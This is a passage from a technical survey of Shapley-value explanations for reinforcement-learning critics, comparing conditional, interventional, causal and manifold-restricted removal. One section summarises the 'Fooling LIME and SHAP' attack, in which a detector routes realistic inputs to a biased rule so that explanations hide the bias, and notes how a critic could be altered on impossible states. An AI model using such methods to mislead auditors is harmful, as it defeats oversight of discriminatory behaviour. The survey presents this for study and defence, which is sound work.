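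Partial Shapley values are open to the objection that they are not Shapley values. The framework of Beechey and colleagues requires a value for every coalition, from no features to all of them, and a limit on how many are hidden departs from that. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that their version keeps linearity, symmetry and nullity but loses efficiency. The loss has a definite form. In each order, the contributions that count run from a coalition of the smallest permitted size $m$ up to the full set, and everything in between cancels. Hence

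$$\sum_{i} \phi_i^{\text{partial}} = v(\mathcal{F}) - \mathbb{E}\big[v(C_m)\big],$$

where $C_m$ is a random coalition of size $m$. The attributions explain the departure from a half-informed estimate instead of an uninformed one.

This change of baseline affects some features much more than others. In the parliament with a simple majority, only the last party to arrive would count, and it never changes the result, so all three parties would get 0 instead of 1/3. On a crowded Connect Four board, suppose the agent's choice depends on knowing three pieces together. The last of the three usually arrives in the second half of the order, so each still gets about 0.29 instead of 0.33. But if either of two pieces is enough, only the first to arrive makes a difference, and it usually arrives too early to count, so each gets about 0.13 instead of 0.5. The objection is therefore serious for redundant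 features but minor for features that work only in combination, such as the pieces in a winning line, which may be why the limit did so little harm in the test. Using all coalitions would restore efficiency, but with PI-100 this would mean including values that are close to noise.

A value function should suffer less from this noise because there is still an average result to predict when no colours are visible, even though there may be no best move to learn. Wäldchen and colleagues recommend Q-learning for a similar reason. They also define the characteristic function for their network's value output, but explain only the policy output because it chooses the moves. Explaining the value output would be complicated because it was trained on games in which colours kept disappearing. Even on a fully visible board, it estimates the results of players who will sometimes lack information later.

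### Averaging over replacement values

The remaining approach keeps the original critic and averages its output over many possible values of the missing features. It works for any trained critic without changing the agent, but it needs many critic evaluations per coalition and a distribution to draw from. Covert and colleagues list several ways to draw the missing features: each uniformly from its range, each separately from its observed values, all together from one observed state, or all together from states that match the known features.

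Sundararajan and Najmi give a small example in which these choices produce different results. Two features are either both 0 or both 1, equally often, and the output is their product. Drawing both features from one observed state gives an average output of 0.5, while drawing them separately gives 0.25 because half of the separate draws combine a 0 with a 1. When both features are 1, each receives a Shapley value of 0.25 with joint draws and 0.375 with separate draws.

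Matching the known features exactly, as the prediction game does, becomes a problem when they are continuous. A speed of 13.72 metres per second may appear only once in a log of a vehicle's journeys. Once that speed is known, the only matching state is the one being explained, and the same is true of every other feature with a unique value. The first of these features to be added therefore gets the entire difference from the baseline, and since each is equally likely to be first, they all get equal shares. With four such features, each would get a quarter, even if the critic used only one.

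Sundararajan and Najmi found that a tiny amount of noise in the data could cause this in a model of diabetes progression. They then counted patients as matching if their values were close (within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations) rather than identical. This made the attributions less sensitive to noise, but the two widths gave different results, and they found no clear way to decide how much smoothing to use.

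## Conditional and interventional expectations

If the missing features are drawn independently of the known ones, there is no need to search for matching states. This gives the interventional expectation, while the prediction game uses the conditional expectation. Researchers have argued since about 2019 over which one a Shapley explanation should use.

### Two ways to weight the missing features

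Let $p$ be the reference distribution, and let $\bar C$ contain the features outside the coalition $C$. The two characteristic functions are

$$v_s^{\text{cond}}(C) = \sum_{s'_{\bar C}} p(s'_{\bar C} \mid s_C)\, V(s_C, s'_{\bar C}), \qquad v_s^{\text{int}}(C) = \sum_{s'_{\bar C}} p(s'_{\bar C})\, V(s_C, s'_{\bar C}).$$

The conditional and interventional expectations differ only in how they weight the possible values of the missing features. The conditional expectation weights these values by how often they occur with the known ones, and the interventional expectation weights them by how often they occur overall. To compute the interventional expectation, one takes states from the agent's log, overwrites the known features with their values in $s$, and averages the critic's outputs. All the missing values in one draw come from the same logged state, which preserves their dependence on each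 other but removes their dependence on the known features.

Conditional values are also called "observational" or "on-manifold", and interventional values are also called "marginal" or "off-manifold". Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation but approximated it with the interventional one. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used implementations default to the interventional version. The early applications of SHAP to value functions also used the interventional version, so Beechey and colleagues classify them as an interventional variant of the prediction game.

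If the known features are independent of the missing ones, $p(s'_{\bar C} \mid s_C) = p(s'_{\bar C})$ and the two expectations are equal for any critic. In the two-column gridworld, for example, the agent's column gives no information about its row, so both rules give the same attributions. Even when features are dependent, both rules give the same value to the empty coalition and the same value to the full one, so their attributions have the same sum, although individual features may receive different amounts.

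A linear critic shows how the shares move. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, use a model with three features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and coefficients of 1, 2 and 3. They explain its output when every feature equals 1. The interventional attribution of a feature is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which gives 1, 2 and 3. If the features are independent, the conditional attributions are the same. Now suppose the second and third features are normally distributed with correlation $\rho$. Knowing one of them changes the best guess for the other from 0 to $\rho$, and the conditional attributions become

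$$\phi_1 = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = 2 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}, \qquad \phi_3 = 3 - \tfrac{\rho}{2}.$$

As the correlation approaches 1, the two features approach equal credit of 2.5 each, while their interventional attributions stay at 2 and 3.

### Two critics that agree on every sign

In the road-sign example, the vehicle encounters two signs equally often: (right, 10 miles), where the value is 8, and (left, 2 miles), where it is 9. Interventional removal also combines the arrow of one sign with the distance of the other. Let the critic's output be $q$ for (right, 2 miles) and $r$ for (left, 10 miles). The vehicle never encounters these signs, so training does not determine $q$ or $r$.

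At the first sign, the baseline is 8.5 and the full value is 8 under both rules. Conditional removal gives each feature −0.25, as before, because either one alone identifies the sign. With interventional removal, the coalition values are $(8+q)/2$ for the direction and $(8+r)/2$ for the distance. Hence

$$\phi_{\text{direction}} = \tfrac12\Big[\Big(\tfrac{8+q}{2} - 8.5\Big) + \Big(8 - \tfrac{8+r}{2}\Big)\Big] = \frac{q-r}{4} - 0.25,$$

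and the distance receives the rest of the −0.5. The two rules agree only if $q = r$.

Suppose one critic uses only the distance, and outputs 9 for any sign showing 2 miles and 8 for any sign showing 10, so $q = 9$ and $r = 8$. Interventional removal then gives the direction 0 and the distance −0.5. A second critic uses only the direction, so $q = 8$ and $r = 9$, which reverses the attributions. Both critics give the same outputs at every sign the vehicle meets, so conditional removal gives both the same explanation, −0.25 for each feature. The main dispute is over whether this is a strength or a failure.

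### Correlation that the agent creates

In the dice game, all 36 pairs occur, so neither rule evaluates the critic on an impossible state, but the two rules still give different results. For the state (3,6), interventional removal draws the missing die's number from all those the agent encounters on that die, whatever the other die shows.

| Known in (3,6) | Conditional value | Interventional value |
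|---|---|---|
| Neither die | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| The 3 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| The 6 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Both dice | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| **Attribution of the 3** | −0.22 | −0.20 |
| **Attribution of the 6** | +0.23 | +0.21 |

The conditional attributions are about a tenth larger because they also include credit for what each die reveals about the other. The earlier rule of thumb, that a die has a negative attribution exactly when the agent re-rolls it, also holds with interventional removal.

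The dice are fair and their rolls are independent. The correlation comes partly from the policy, which keeps a 4 only beside a 6, and partly from time. Time would correlate the dice even under a simpler policy that treats each die separately, keeping 5s and 6s and re-rolling the rest. The dice would then be independent at any given decision, but both would likely be low (4 or less) early in an episode and high later. Pooled over all decisions, each die is low half the time under this policy. If the dice were independent across the pooled states, both would be low in 25% of them, but the actual figure is 29%.

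If the reference states came from an agent that acts at random, the dice would be independent and the two rules would agree. The trained agent's behavior therefore causes the entire difference between the rules in this game. Correlations between features usually exist before the model does in supervised learning, but in reinforcement learning further training can change them even if the environment stays the same.

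Under interventional removal, as under conditional removal, every feature's signed attribution averages to zero over the reference distribution, so switching rules does not make this mean more informative. The mean interventional value of a coalition $C$ is the average of $V(s_C, s'_{\bar C})$ over states $s$ and $s'$ drawn independently from that distribution. Swapping the names of the two states shows that $C$ and its complement $\bar C$ have the same mean value. Each step in the Shapley formula that adds feature $i$ to $C$ therefore cancels, on average, the equally weighted step that adds $i$ to the features outside $C \cup \{i\}$.

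### The case for interventional removal

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) base their case on causality. They distinguish a feature of the object from the number entered into the algorithm. A car has a real speed, and the critic receives a number for it. Only the number causes the critic's output. To measure the number's effect, one should set it to a chosen value and leave the other inputs as they would otherwise have been.

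Causal inference writes this operation as $do(X_C = x_C)$ to distinguish it from merely observing that $X_C = x_C$. An observation also changes what one should expect of the other inputs, so the resulting change in the average output may be due to them. Setting the inputs breaks that link, and because the inputs directly determine the output, the result is exactly the interventional expectation:

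$$\mathbb{E}\big[V \mid do(X_C = s_C)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_C, S_{\bar C})\big].$$

The argument does not require knowing how the real features influence each other. It also reverses the usual view of SHAP, because it implies that the interventional "approximation" is the correct quantity and that trying to improve it by estimating conditional averages is a mistake.

One example is a function that returns the first of two binary features, which always have the same value. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. Interventional removal attributes all of this to the first feature, whereas conditional removal attributes 0.25 to each, although the function ignores the second. The second feature can also receive credit when the correlation is imperfect. In a version from *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), the two features match with probability $p$. When both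 are 1, conditional removal attributes $(2p-1)/4$ to the second feature, which is 0.2 if the features match 90% of the time.

This is a serious defect for someone debugging a critic. Conditional removal gives half the credit to the distance, even though a fault in the distance reading could not affect the critic that uses only the direction.

Beechey and colleagues reply that features are rarely exactly irrelevant, because learned networks tend to use every available feature to some degree. This makes a guaranteed zero less appealing, but the main point still holds. If a network gives a feature a tiny weight, the feature's interventional attribution will usually be tiny too, while its conditional attribution may be as large as that of the feature the network mainly relies on. Their other objection is stronger. When features are dependent, interventional attribution may require the critic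 to evaluate states that do not exist, and changes in the critic's output on such states have no clear interpretation.

### The case for conditional removal

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, start from the fact that different functions can agree on all real data, which also concerns Janzing and colleagues. If the features satisfy some constraint, one can rewrite a model in many forms without changing its output on any real input. Conditional attributions are the same for all these forms because they depend only on outputs for inputs that occur. Interventional attributions depend on the form, so someone can change the explanation without changing the prediction for any real input.

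They tested this with a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They fine-tuned a copy with a penalty for depending on the person's sex, and the copy still made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data. Its interventional attribution for sex, aggregated over the data, fell to zero. The conditional attributions were similar for both networks because the other features still carried the information.

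The zero correctly describes the input's effect, since changing the recorded sex would barely alter the second network's output. It misleads only a reader who takes it to mean that the predictions are unrelated to sex. But a regulator concerned with the predictions cares most about whether they are related to sex.

Conditional attributions also have a meaning that does not depend on the network. Frye and colleagues show that for an ideal classifier they describe how well each feature predicts the label. A similar result holds for an exact value function. If $V = V^\pi$ and $G$ is the return from a randomly chosen moment of the agent's experience, then

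$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^\pi(S) \mid S_C = s_C\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[G \mid S] \,\big|\, S_C = s_C\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[G \mid S_C = s_C\big].$$

The coalition value is the average actual return when the features in $C$ have these values. One could estimate it from the agent's records without a critic. Frye and colleagues checked the classifier version with a random forest that predicts LSD use from whether people had taken ten other drugs. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features, and the resulting Shapley values agreed with the original forest's conditional attributions.

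A further experiment tested explanations against a known answer, using 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all the features lay near 0 or all lay near 1. In the remaining outliers, the first five features lay near the opposite value from the other fifteen. A detector classified every point correctly, so those five features should have received the five largest attributions. With interventional removal, a quarter of the explanations failed this test at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional removal failed far less often. Interventional removal failed more because it can combine half of a normal point near 0 with half of one near 1, which creates an outlier.

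This result is harder for the other side to dismiss than the census example, because the detector was perfectly accurate and the only question was why it flagged a point. But the result depends on very strong correlations. In the dice game, where the correlation is mild, both rules lead to the same conclusions.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* proposes a compromise that keeps the interventional weights but uses only completions on the data manifold, the region where real data occur. This changes nothing in the dice game, because every pair occurs. At the first road sign, it leaves only one completion, so every coalition that contains a feature has the value 8. The attributions are again −0.25 each, so the direction gets credit even though the critic uses only the distance. When two features determine each other completely, no rule that avoids impossible states can show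 which one the critic uses.

### True to the model or true to the data?

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between the two rules depends on the purpose of the explanation. Interventional attributions are "true to the model" and suit someone who wants to understand a particular model. Conditional attributions are "true to the data" and suit someone who uses the model to learn about the world. They support each half of the argument with an experiment.

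In the first test, a logistic regression predicts whether a borrower will default. Each applicant's features were ranked by attribution, and up to ten were replaced, in that order, with their averages. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. The test favors the interventional ranking almost by construction, because replacing a feature with its mean in a linear model changes the output by exactly that feature's interventional attribution. The test also assumes that an applicant can change one feature while the others stay the same.

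In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of them plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to select one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 genes because they gave credit to genes the lasso had dropped. This advantage was partly due to the lasso, since interventional attributions did better when the model was instead an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated features.

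The choice of attributions for a value function depends on what the user wants to know. An engineer who suspects that the critic relies on the wrong sensor needs interventional attributions. A passenger who wants to know which readings indicate a short journey needs conditional ones, as does anyone playing the prediction game. The term "SHAP values" alone does not specify which kind is meant.

Later work has largely accepted this division, but the argument continues. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) described an "ongoing debate" and said the disadvantage of the conditional version is that it requires conditional averages that are difficult to estimate. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends interventional values for debugging and for discovering mechanisms, and conditional values for measuring predictive importance. It notes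 that Aas, Jullum and Løland took the opposite side from Janzing and colleagues for risk management, where they feared implausibly large attributions for highly correlated features. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* points out that two current packages for computing conditional importances, shapr and xplainfi, do not supply confidence intervals with established guarantees, so users cannot easily tell a real difference between features from an estimation error.

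*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that switching rules may not give a stable ranking of strongly correlated features. It proves that conditional attributions remain unstable when two such features have equal causal effects and equivalent positions in the causal graph. In the road-sign example, interventional removal ranks the distance first for one critic and the direction first for the other, although both critics are equally accurate. Conditional removal produces a tie, which any small estimation error will break at random. In a test where the two effects differed by 0.10, the ranking flipped at a rate of 0.48 with marginal attributions and 0.34 with the SHAP package's "interventional" mode. The paper cautions that this mode does not exactly implement the theoretical quantity, so the 0.34 rate is evidence about the software.

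### Changing the input and changing the environment

The intervention that Janzing and colleagues describe changes a number in the critic's input, but not the car, the road or the agent's behaviour. The word "interventional" may wrongly suggest that the attribution predicts what would happen if the feature itself changed.

Suppose the vehicle steers by the arrow alone and someone repaints the arrow on the second sign from left to right. The vehicle turns off the map and its return is −1, but the critic that uses only the distance still outputs 9. At the first junction, both routes are equally long, so repainting that arrow leaves the return at 8, but the estimate of the critic that uses only the direction rises to 9. In both cases, the input's effect on the critic's output differs from the feature's effect on the return.

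A critic trained on repainted signs would correct these errors, with $q = -1$ and $r = 8$. But its interventional attributions at the first sign would be −2.5 for the direction and +2 for the distance. The direction receives a large negative attribution even though the arrow points the right way, because interventional removal also pairs the arrow with a distance of 2 miles, in which case following it would take the vehicle off the map. Correct outputs for all four combinations therefore do not ensure that the attributions describe the vehicle's actual journey well, since arrows and distances always match on that journey.

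### Causal and asymmetric Shapley values

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Sijben et al., 2020) applies the intervention to the features themselves rather than to the model's inputs. Fixing a feature then changes only the features it influences. The characteristic function is still $\mathbb{E}[V(S) \mid do(S_C = s_C)]$, but the missing features now follow their distribution after the intervention.

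A feature's attribution can include a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change the feature causes in the critic's output while the missing features keep their distribution. The indirect effect is the change in output that results from the feature's effect on the missing features. Ordinary interventional attributions include only direct effects.

The result depends on why two features are correlated. If they share a common cause, fixing one does not affect the other, and Heskes and colleagues find that causal values equal interventional ones. If the features influence each other, causal values equal conditional ones. If the first influences the second but not the reverse, the method treats the first as conditional removal would and the second as interventional removal would.

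Features of a state often have common causes in earlier states and actions. The vehicle's position determines both the arrow's direction and the distance, so causal values at the road signs would equal the interventional ones. If each sign were instead electronic and set its arrow from the distance, the influence would run one way. Fixing the distance at 10 miles would make the arrow point right, but fixing the arrow would not move the vehicle.

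In 2020, Frye, Rowat and Feige proposed asymmetric Shapley values, a different way to use causal knowledge. These values keep the conditional expectation but average only over orders of arrival in which causes precede their effects. This gives up the symmetry axiom. Efficiency still holds because the contributions in each order add up to the same total. The table compares the rules at the first sign when the distance sets the arrow.

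| Rule | Critic reads only distance: direction, distance | Critic reads only direction: direction, distance |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | −0.25, −0.25 | −0.25, −0.25 |
| Interventional | 0, −0.5 | −0.5, 0 |
| Causal | 0, −0.5 | −0.25, −0.25 |
| Asymmetric | 0, −0.5 | 0, −0.5 |

For the critic that reads only the direction, causal values give the distance half the credit because the distance determines the direction. Asymmetric values give the distance all the credit, whichever feature the critic reads, because the distance always comes first in the ordering and the direction then adds no information. They are useful for finding the original source of the information, but not for finding which feature the critic reads. Both methods need a causal graph, and reversing an edge in it moves credit to the wrong feature. If the order of two features is unknown, asymmetric values are the same as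 conditional values.

Beechey and colleagues list causal orderings as a possible extension of their framework but have not developed it. Anyone who did would have to decide whether to include the agent's own policy in the causal graph. In the dice game, a 6 on one die leads the agent to keep a 4 on the other. Turning one die to 6 by hand at the moment of the estimate would not change the other die, but turning it one decision earlier might have changed it.

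### A robot arm and a lever

Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021), in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, applied the causal method to an agent that controls a robot arm. The arm has to move a lever from a random starting angle to a random target angle. The state has eight features: three joint angles, the opening of the gripper, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. The agent outputs movements for the three joints and a command to open or close the gripper. They trained the agent in simulation, ran it for 15 episodes on the real arm, and explained its actions at three moments: pushing, grasping and pulling the lever.

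They compared causal values with KernelSHAP, a standard implementation that uses interventional removal. The causal method needs an ordering of the features. They put the target angle first, then the three joint angles, then the gripper opening and the two distances, and finally the lever's current angle. The joint angles determine where the gripper is, so fixing them also changes the distances.

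The causal method generally gave more credit to the joint angles, and KernelSHAP gave more to the distances. Under KernelSHAP, the two distances accounted for more than half of the total magnitude for three of the four actions during the pull. Both sets of features contain much of the same information about the arm's position, so credit is divided here as it was in the road-sign example. Remman and colleagues prefer the causal result because the agent controls the joints directly and needs their positions.

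The result for the grasp was less convincing. The causal method ranked the lever's current angle lowest overall, although the agent presumably needs that angle to grasp the lever. The paper suggests that the method gave some of the angle's credit to features earlier in the ordering. It also acknowledges two faults in the ordering, both imposed by the software. The ordering had to include the target angle, which the paper regards as causally unrelated to the other features, and it had to let the joints influence the gripper opening. The target angle's attributions were about the same under both methods, which suggests that including it did little harm.

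The researchers also assumed that the three joints influence each other, so their method treats correlations among the joints as causal. But the agent commands each joint separately, and much of the correlation may reflect how it has learned to move them together, as with the dice. The study has no known correct answer to check the explanations against, and its claim that causal explanations agree better with human intuition rests on the researchers' own judgement of three moments.

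All of these results concern the agent's actions. Training also produced a critic, which estimates the value of a state-action pair, but Remman and colleagues did not generate explanations for it. Extending the causal method to the critic would require deciding where the action belongs in the ordering. If the action comes after the state features, fixing a joint angle also changes what the agent does, so the attribution combines the feature's effect on the value estimate with its effect on behaviour. Holding the action fixed, as the action-value game does, keeps these effects separate.

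## State combinations the value function never learned

Interventional removal evaluates the critic on states that combine parts of two others, and some of these combinations never occurred during training. In tic-tac-toe, suppose the three known squares all hold the agent's Xs. The other six squares come from a second board, where both of the opponent's Os are on the three known squares and the agent's two Xs are elsewhere. The combined board has five Xs and no Os. The critic still returns a value for it, which enters the Shapley formula like any other.

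### What a correct value would be

For some composites, no correct value exists. If the same player always starts, only 5,478 of the $3^9 = 19{,}683$ arrangements of X, O and blank on a tic-tac-toe board can arise in play. A state's value is the average return from that state onward, and the rules do not define how play continues from a board with five Xs and no O. Someone could program a simulator to continue from that board, but its returns would reflect the programmer's convention. The robot arm has the same problem, because combining joint angles from one moment with gripper distances from another can describe a physically impossible arm.

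Other composites are possible states that the agent never reaches. For example, an agent that always opens in the centre never reaches a board on which it opened in a corner. Such a board has an exact value, the expected return if someone set up the board and the agent continued with its usual policy, but the critic has not learned it. The policy has not been trained on such boards either, so the agent may play badly from them, and the correct value may be lower than the return a good player would achieve.

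Rare states also have a correct value, but the critic has learned about them from few returns. Training usually weights errors by how often a state occurs, so a large error in a rare state adds little to the total training error. Interventional removal can give the same state far more weight. Suppose two binary features are each 0 or 1 equally often and agree 99% of the time. When we explain the state (1,1) and only the first feature is known, conditional removal gives (1,0) a weight of 0.01, while interventional removal gives it 0.5. If the critic overestimates (1,0) by 4 points, the first feature's attribution rises by 0.01 under conditional removal and by 0.99 under interventional removal.

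### Why the errors persist

Most critics learn partly from their own estimates, so an error in an unfamiliar state can spread to a familiar one. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) uses the term "extrapolation error" for the assignment of unrealistic values to unseen state-action pairs. The paper studies batch reinforcement learning, now usually called offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot collect more data.

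The value estimate for a state-action pair can be wrong for three reasons. The dataset may contain nothing similar to the pair. It may contain too few samples of a random transition to average correctly over the possible next states. And training weights errors by how often pairs appear in the dataset, which may differ from how often they occur under the current policy.

Their experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. One learner trained on all the data another agent had collected in a million steps of very noisy exploration. A second trained alongside the agent collecting the data, on the same transitions. A third trained on a million transitions from a trained expert. All three performed much worse than the agent that had collected their data, and their value estimates were unstable or diverged. The second case is the most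 informative because both agents used the same algorithm and data, and only one of them chose the actions. In the third case, the critic overestimated the value of actions the expert had not taken, and the learner soon began to choose them.

An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick actions whose values are overestimated. If it learns online, it tries such an action, gets a lower return than estimated, and the critic's estimate falls. An agent trained only on a fixed dataset can't try the action, so this correction never happens.

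These experiments concern unfamiliar actions, whereas removing features creates unfamiliar states. The problem is worse for impossible states, because even an online agent cannot visit them to correct its estimates. Play never produces a board with five Xs and no O, so a critic trained online gets no more data about that board than one trained on a fixed dataset. The agent also never has to act in such states, so errors there do not lower its returns, and good performance does not show that the critic's output there is sensible.

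Fujimoto and colleagues prove that tabular Q-learning on a fixed dataset converges to the optimal values of an altered environment. In that environment, taking an action that the dataset doesn't contain for the current state ends the episode, with a reward equal to the initial value estimate for that state-action pair.

Their remedy is to have a second network generate actions that resemble those in the dataset, and to choose only among these. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested a version of this method on Atari games, using data from a single policy. This version outperformed the other algorithms, which did worse than that policy. The algorithms with the best results also had stable value estimates. Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2020, instead lowers the value estimates of actions missing from the dataset. This protects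 the agent, but attributions in the action-value game would include part of the penalty, because they also depend on the action's estimated value in states where the dataset never shows it.

Fujimoto and colleagues measured returns and value estimates, not attributions. Beechey and Şimşek measured how closely approximate attributions match exact ones for the same agent, but this comparison doesn't measure how much the critic's errors distort both. Experiments on supervised models give some idea of how large the distortion can be.

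### Evidence from supervised learning

Permutation importance is an older method that shuffles one column of a dataset and measures how much worse the model's predictions get. Shuffling breaks the column's link to the others, just as interventional removal does. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) uses simple examples to show that the results can mislead, and identifies extrapolation by flexible models as a significant source of error. The direction of the bias depends on the learning method and on how the features are related, so no general formula can correct it.

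*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) classifies SHAP as a permutation-based measure. Its examples of the impossible data that shuffling can create include retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. It proposes three ways to restrict the shuffling, one of which maps the data's quantiles to a normal distribution and back to keep the altered points closer to the data. The restricted measures were much better at identifying the variables that generated the data.

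Someone can also exploit extrapolation deliberately. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that discriminate on real inputs but look harmless to an explanation method. Each one combines three parts:

- a biased rule that uses only a sensitive feature, such as race;
- a harmless rule that uses one or two features unrelated to it;
- a detector that sends realistic inputs to the biased rule and all others to the harmless one.

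The detector for SHAP was a random forest trained to tell real records from altered copies. Each copy had a random subset of its features replaced with values from the background data, which consisted of 10 cluster centres. The attack succeeded on a record if the sensitive feature no longer had the largest attribution.

| Dataset | Sensitive feature | Success, one harmless feature | Success, two harmless features | Agreement with the biased rule on real data |
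|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 6,172 defendants | Race | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime, 1,994 communities | Share of white residents | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German Credit, 1,000 applicants | Gender | 85% | not tested | 80% |

The last column weakens the most striking result. If the harmless rule agrees with the biased one half the time by chance, 75% agreement means that the detector sent about half of the real communities to the harmless rule. SHAP correctly named the harmless feature for those communities. The same calculation gives only 18% for COMPAS, so most of the successes on COMPAS must come from the artificial inputs.

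On COMPAS, the attack on SHAP began to work when the detector's F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) reached about 0.45, although hiding the bias completely took a very accurate detector. Using 5 or 15 cluster centres at test time made no difference, and replacing missing features with zeros made the attack stronger.

The detector's task would be much easier in a board game. Counting the marks on a tic-tac-toe board identifies most impossible positions and never misclassifies a legal one. Someone could therefore change a critic's outputs on only those impossible boards, which would alter its interventional attributions without affecting any estimate the agent uses.

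### Keeping the averages on the manifold

ManifoldShap, the compromise from *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, protects against such changes by discarding the composites that fall outside a chosen region $Z$:

$$v_s^{\text{man}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_C, S_{\bar C}) \,\big|\, (s_C, S_{\bar C}) \in Z\big] = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_C, S_{\bar C})\,\mathbf{1}_Z(s_C, S_{\bar C})\big]}{\mathbb{P}\big((s_C, S_{\bar C}) \in Z\big)}.$$

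The indicator $\mathbf{1}_Z$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. In practice, a classifier estimates it, and the numerator and denominator use the same random draws.

This gives a guarantee that ordinary interventional values lack. If two critics differ by at most $\delta$ everywhere in $Z$, each coalition value differs by at most $\delta$. A marginal contribution is the difference of two coalition values, so no attribution can change by more than $2\delta$, however much the critics differ outside $Z$.

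The region can be every point where the data's density exceeds a threshold, or the smallest region that holds a given share of the data. For a critic, the choice determines which unfamiliar states remain. A region of all legal boards excludes impossible positions but keeps legal ones the agent never reaches, where the critic's output is still a guess. A region of only visited boards excludes both. A larger region brings the attributions closer to interventional ones but gives less protection from unfamiliar states.

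One experiment used two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that outputs the first. An altered version of the model also added five times the second feature, but only outside a region meant to hold 99.9% of the data. Both models had zero test error. For the altered model, interventional removal gave the second feature the larger attribution at more than half of 500 points. ManifoldShap did so at about 10% of points, up from 4% for the original model. Conditional removal did so at more than 30% of points even for the original model, which ignores the second feature. If the region had been exact, ManifoldShap's attributions should have been the same for both models, so the rise from 4% to 10% probably comes from errors in estimating the region.

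The paper also repeated Slack and colleagues' attack on the COMPAS and Communities and Crime datasets, but with harmless features correlated with race. Interventional and conditional removal both ranked a harmless feature first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most records and never ranked a harmless feature first. These comparisons treat the interventional attributions of the unaltered model as correct, which puts conditional removal at a disadvantage.

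Yeh and colleagues proposed a different compromise in 2022, which multiplies the model's output by the density of the data so that unlikely composites count for little. The attributions then explain the product instead of the model. If two independent features follow standard normal distributions and the model is $f(x) = \exp(x_1^2/2)$, the product is

$$f(x)\,p(x) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\exp\!\Big(\frac{x_1^2}{2}\Big)\exp\!\Big(-\frac{x_1^2 + x_2^2}{2}\Big) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{x_2^2}{2}\Big).$$

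The first feature, the only one the model uses, has disappeared and receives zero.

### When one feature identifies the state

Conditional removal has its own problem with continuous features, the equal split mentioned earlier. If no other state in the log shares any feature value with $s$, then $v_s(C) = V(s)$ for every non-empty coalition $C$. Only feature $i$'s contribution to the empty coalition remains, which has a weight of $0!\,(n-1)!/n! = 1/n$ in the Shapley formula. With $b$ as the baseline,

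$$\phi_i = \frac{V(s) - b}{n} \quad \text{for every feature } i.$$

This result depends on the critic only through its estimate for $s$ and its average estimate. Suppose a robot's critic outputs 10 if the gripper holds an object and 0 if it does not, and each happens half the time. The other nine features are continuous sensor readings unrelated to the gripper. When the robot holds an object, the gripper feature should get the whole +5 difference from the average estimate, but Shapley values computed from the log give each of the ten features +0.5.

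A larger log does not help, because two draws from a continuous distribution coincide with probability zero. The usual checks do not detect the problem either, because the attributions have the correct sum and each feature's signed mean over the log is zero, as it should be. The only visible sign is that every feature receives the same attribution.

An equal split can also be correct, as in an example from Sundararajan and Najmi where a model outputs the square of its second feature. The inputs (1,1) and (1,2) are common and equally frequent, while (5,5) is extremely rare. At (5,5), the output is 25 against an average of about 2.5, and each feature gets 11.25. The model ignores the first feature, but that feature is 5 only when the second is also 5, so an observer could predict 25 from either feature alone. The robot's sensor readings, by contrast, give no information about the gripper and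 appear informative only because the log contains each reading once.

Smoothing gives information about individual features only if the window for a match is neither too narrow nor too wide. If it is so narrow that only $s$ matches, the features again get equal shares. If it is so wide that every state matches, every incomplete coalition has the baseline value $b$, and the last feature to arrive gets the whole difference $V(s)-b$. Each feature is equally likely to be last, so each again gets $(V(s)-b)/n$.

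With many features, even a reasonable window matches too few logged states. Suppose a log holds 100,000 states with independent, normally distributed features, and the state being explained is average in all of them. About 16,000 logged states lie within 0.2 standard deviations of it on one given feature, 63 on four features at once, and fewer than two on six. The robot arm has eight features, so its largest coalitions would often match only the state itself. The number of matches falls more slowly when features are correlated.

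One can choose the width by trying several and keeping the one that best predicts the critic's output on states left out of the log. This criterion suits the prediction game because its coalition values are the estimates with the smallest mean squared error.

Another remedy is to train a network to predict the critic's estimate from whichever features are known. The network can get zero error on the log by memorising which state each unique reading belongs to, but this reproduces the equal split. Preventing this requires limiting the network's flexibility or testing it on held-out states, so the attributions depend on how the network was trained. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* describes such a network as even harder to train than the original model.

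The 2025 framework by Beechey and colleagues does not cover continuous state spaces. Beechey and Şimşek suggest learning a model of the state distribution, which could fill the gaps between logged states. If that model generates combinations that never occur, the critic has to extrapolate again.

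## Computing the attributions

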